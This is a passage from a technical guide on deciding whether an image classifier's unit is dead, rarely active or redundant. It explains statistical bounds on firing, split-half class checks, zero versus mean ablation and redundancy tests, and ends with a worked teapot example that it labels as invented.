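The rule is common in medicine, where a small trial may show no cases of a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact formula and warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups such as age groups. In a classifier, the subgroups are classes, so a unit that is silent on all 50 validation images of an ImageNet class could still fire on up to 6 percent of new images of that class.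 With only five images, 3/*n* is a poor approximation, and the exact formula gives 45 percent.

The 95 percent confidence applies to one unit at a time. If a layer had 1,000 units that each fired on 1.2 percent of inputs, about 50 of them would be silent on a batch of 256. Across 1,000 units, using a bound of roughly 10/*n* instead of 3/*n* keeps the risk of setting even one unit's bound too low below 5 percent.

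The rule also assumes independent, random inputs. Frames from one video provide much less evidence than the same number of separate photographs. Even the full training set isn't quite a random sample, because training adjusted the unit's weights to those images. Held-out images give a fairer estimate of how often the unit will fire on new ones.

### Find the preferred class on one half and confirm it on the other

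If the unit does fire, one can compute its mean output for each class. Some class will always have the highest mean, even if the unit fires at random, so the preferred class should be tested on different images from those used to choose it. To do this, one can split the data into halves with the same number of images per class, keeping near-duplicates in the same half, then find the class with the highest mean in the first half and check that class's mean in the second.

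Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes of 50 images each, and a unit fires on 100 random images, 50 in each half of the data. The class it fires on most in the first half might have two or three firings. In the second half, that class would have 50/1,000 = 0.05 expected firings, so there is about a 95 percent chance that it has none. By contrast, a unit that fires on 60 percent of one class would fire on about 15 of that class's 25 images in each half.

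A unit that fails this check may still be useful. It could respond to something that many classes share, such as a watermark or a blurred background, so you still need to ablate it.

Next, one can look at images that make the unit fire. These should be chosen at random, because the images that produce the strongest responses can be unrepresentative, as they were for the AlexNet unit that seemed to detect monarch butterflies.

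Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting images by eye can lead to cherry-picking, and compare it to a Rorschach test that reinforces a researcher's biases. One safeguard is to write down what you think the unit detects, mix images that activate it with images from the same class that don't, and ask someone else to sort them using only your description. You can then use the description to predict the effect of ablation. If the unit detects spouts, removing it should hurt classification more for teapots with a visible spout than for other teapots.

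### Check the outgoing weights

Multiplying the unit's largest output by its outgoing weights shows how much it can contribute to the next layer. For a unit in the last hidden layer, this may make ablation unnecessary. Removing an output *h* changes the gap between two class scores by *h* times the difference between the unit's weights to those classes. Removing the unit therefore can't change any answer if its largest output times the difference between its largest and smallest outgoing weights is less than the winning class's lead on every image.

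In earlier layers, a unit's contribution passes through other units before it reaches the class scores, so a small change can grow or disappear on the way. Finding out which happens requires ablating the unit.

### Ablate the unit and count changed answers

One can test whether a unit is useless by fixing its output at zero after the activation function (zero ablation) and comparing the network's answers with the original ones. Setting only the incoming weights to zero may not be enough, because a positive bias or a learned normalisation offset can leave the unit with a constant output. In evaluation mode, zero ablation can change the network's answers only for images on which the unit fires, so one only has to rerun those.

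An ablation test should report overall accuracy, accuracy on each class, and the number of changed answers. If removing a unit makes three correct answers wrong and three wrong answers right, overall accuracy stays the same although six answers have changed. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) studied why very wide networks contain so many removable units. They measured the share of predicted test labels that stayed the same after ablation because, they point out, preserving accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for two networks to compute the same function.

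An ablation can also help some classes and hurt others. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed single units from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

One can test whether a unit is useless by removing it and measuring the damage before any further training. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters from VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, and found that one round of retraining repaired most of the damage. This is useful if you plan to retrain a pruned network anyway, but it doesn't mean that the filters were useless before you removed them.

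### Zero or the mean?

The value that replaces a unit's activation matters because a poor choice can itself increase the loss. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes the information a component provides about the input, from "spoofing", which inserts false information. They propose using the constant that gives the lowest loss, since any extra loss from another constant must be due to spoofing.

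They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, the loss from their method was 11 percent of the loss from zero ablation and 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore greatly exaggerated how much these components mattered. But the components were attention heads and whole blocks of units, for which zero may be an unusual value.

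For ReLU image classifiers, the evidence is mixed on whether setting a unit to zero or to its mean does less damage. Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of feature maps from CIFAR-10 networks and found that setting them to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. In their fully connected networks, the better choice depended on the activation function, the regularisation and the order of removal. Zero was better with dropout, while the mean was sometimes better in the first layer of networks with weight decay.

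When testing a unit that rarely fires, it hardly matters whether one replaces its output with zero or with its mean. If the unit fires on a fraction *f* of inputs and contributes *c* to the next layer each time, its mean contribution is *fc*, so the two replacements differ by only a small fraction of *c*.

| | Change on inputs where the unit fires | Change on all other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −*c* | 0 |
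| Mean ablation | −(1 − *f*)*c* | +*fc* |

With *f* = 0.0006 and *c* = 3, mean ablation removes 2.998 instead of 3 when the unit fires and adds 0.0018 on all other images. These additions can matter if you ablate many units at once. For 500 such units whose contributions have the same sign, they add up to 0.9 on nearly every image.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) suggest replacing a neuron's output with its most common value, which is zero for a nearly dead ReLU unit. In their vision transformer, an image classifier built around attention, they found no statistically significant difference among this method, zero ablation and mean ablation.

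The choice between zero and mean ablation matters for a unit that fires on most inputs. Zero ablation can make a unit with a constant output look important, while mean ablation of the same unit changes nothing. For units that fire often, it is worth using both methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

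### When removing one unit changes nothing

A network can keep its answers after losing a unit because other units provide enough of the same evidence. Suppose two units each add 4 to the correct class's lead. If the lead is 6 with both units, it is 2 with either one and −2 with neither, so removing one unit leaves the answer correct but removing both makes it wrong.

Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together from their digit network did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. *Frivolous Units* also distinguishes whether you can remove a unit by itself from whether you can remove it along with others.

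To test for redundancy, one can find units in the same layer that fire on many of the same images, then compare the damage from ablating these partners alone with the damage from ablating them together with the tested unit. The difference shows what the unit contributes when its partners are gone. As a control, one can ablate the same number of random units with similar firing fractions, since removing more units usually does more damage.

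A strictly dead unit doesn't need to be tested for whether it takes over when other units in its layer are removed. Removing them doesn't change its inputs, so it stays inactive. Removing units from an earlier layer could make it fire, though, if their outputs were holding its pre-activation below zero. Language models can also compensate for damage, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair.

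Ablating a single unit can do harm even when the unit is redundant, as Casper and colleagues show with a constructed example. Suppose two units both output *h*, and their outgoing weights are 50.5 and −49.5, so the next layer receives 1 × *h*. Removing the second unit leaves 50.5*h*, which could ruin the network's answer. Yet you could delete either unit without changing the result if you set the other's weight to 1.

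### Other data and earlier stages of training

Repeating the ablation on held-out images can reveal effects that don't show up on the training images. A network is often very confident on its training images, so removing a unit may narrow the gap between the top two class scores without changing the predicted class. The gap is usually smaller on new images, so removing the same unit can change more predictions.

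One can then repeat the firing check on the kind of images the network will process in use, such as photographs taken at night or with a different camera. If a unit that was dead on the training set fires on these images, ablating it while testing on them shows whether it helps or harms performance. Morcos and colleagues left open how a network's reliance on single units changes when the test data differ from the training data.

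None of these tests shows whether the network needed the unit during training, because they all start from a network trained with the unit in place. To find out, you would have to mask the unit early in training, finish training, and compare several such runs with runs that mask a random unit. Even then, another unit might learn to do the same job, so good final accuracy wouldn't prove that the original unit had done nothing.

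### From plot to verdict: an invented example

A classifier has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. The activity plot for one unit in its last hidden layer is flat, and the unit was silent on the last logged batch of 256 images. By the rule of three, it could still fire on up to 1.2 percent of images.

Over the 50,000 training images, the unit's largest pre-activation is 6.1 and it fires on 240 images (0.48 percent), so it is not dead. It had a 29 percent chance of not firing on any image in a random batch of 256.

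The unit responds mainly to one class, teapots. In the first half of the data, it fires on 121 images, 104 of them teapots. In the second half, it fires on 119 images, 101 of them teapots, when chance would give about one. Its average output when firing is 3.0, so its mean output is 1.23 across all teapot images and 0.014 across all images.

In a random sample of the images that make the unit fire, most show a spout from the side. Many of the sampled images without teapots show jugs. The unit doesn't fire on most teapots seen from above.

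The unit's outgoing weight is 0.8 for teapots, −0.5 for jugs, and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other class. An output of 3.0 therefore raises the teapot score relative to the jug score by 3.0 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 3.9, which is enough to decide many close cases.

*Ablation.* Two other units in the layer often fire on the same images. The table shows accuracy on the test images.

| Units set to zero | Teapots | All classes |
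|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76.40% |
| The unit | 70% | 76.29% |
| Its two partners | 76% | 76.34% |
| The unit and its partners | 51% | 76.10% |
| Three random units that fire about as often | 82% | 76.39% |

Removing the unit makes the network misclassify 12 teapots it had classified correctly, and correctly classify one jug it had mistaken for a teapot. All 12 teapots show a spout from the side, as predicted. With only 100 test teapots, the true drop in accuracy on new teapots could be between about 6 and 20 percentage points. When the unit's partners have already been removed, removing it lowers teapot accuracy by a further 25 points instead of 12, so the partners normally make up for part of its loss.

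One test is to run the classifier on other data. On photographs from an online shop, the unit fires on 38 percent of teapots, and removing it lowers teapot accuracy by 9 points.

The unit fires rarely and selectively, and two other units can partly replace it. It is worth keeping if the classifier has to recognise teapots, but you could prune it if teapots will never appear in the inputs.

The next table gives the typical results for each verdict. A unit can match more than one row, as this one does.

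| Verdict | Firing | Preferred class | Ablated alone | Ablated with similar units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | Never; largest pre-activation is zero or less | None | No change | No extra loss |
| Rare and selective | On few inputs, mostly from one class or a few | Confirmed on the second half | Those classes lose accuracy; overall accuracy hardly moves | Loss may grow |
| Rare and noisy | On few inputs, from many classes | Not confirmed | Few answers change, with about as many gains as losses | Little extra loss |
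| Redundant | On few or many inputs | Confirmed or not | Usually little change | Much more loss than from ablating the others without it |
| Small but influential | On many inputs, with low outputs and large outgoing weights | Confirmed or not | Clear loss, even with mean ablation | Loss may grow |
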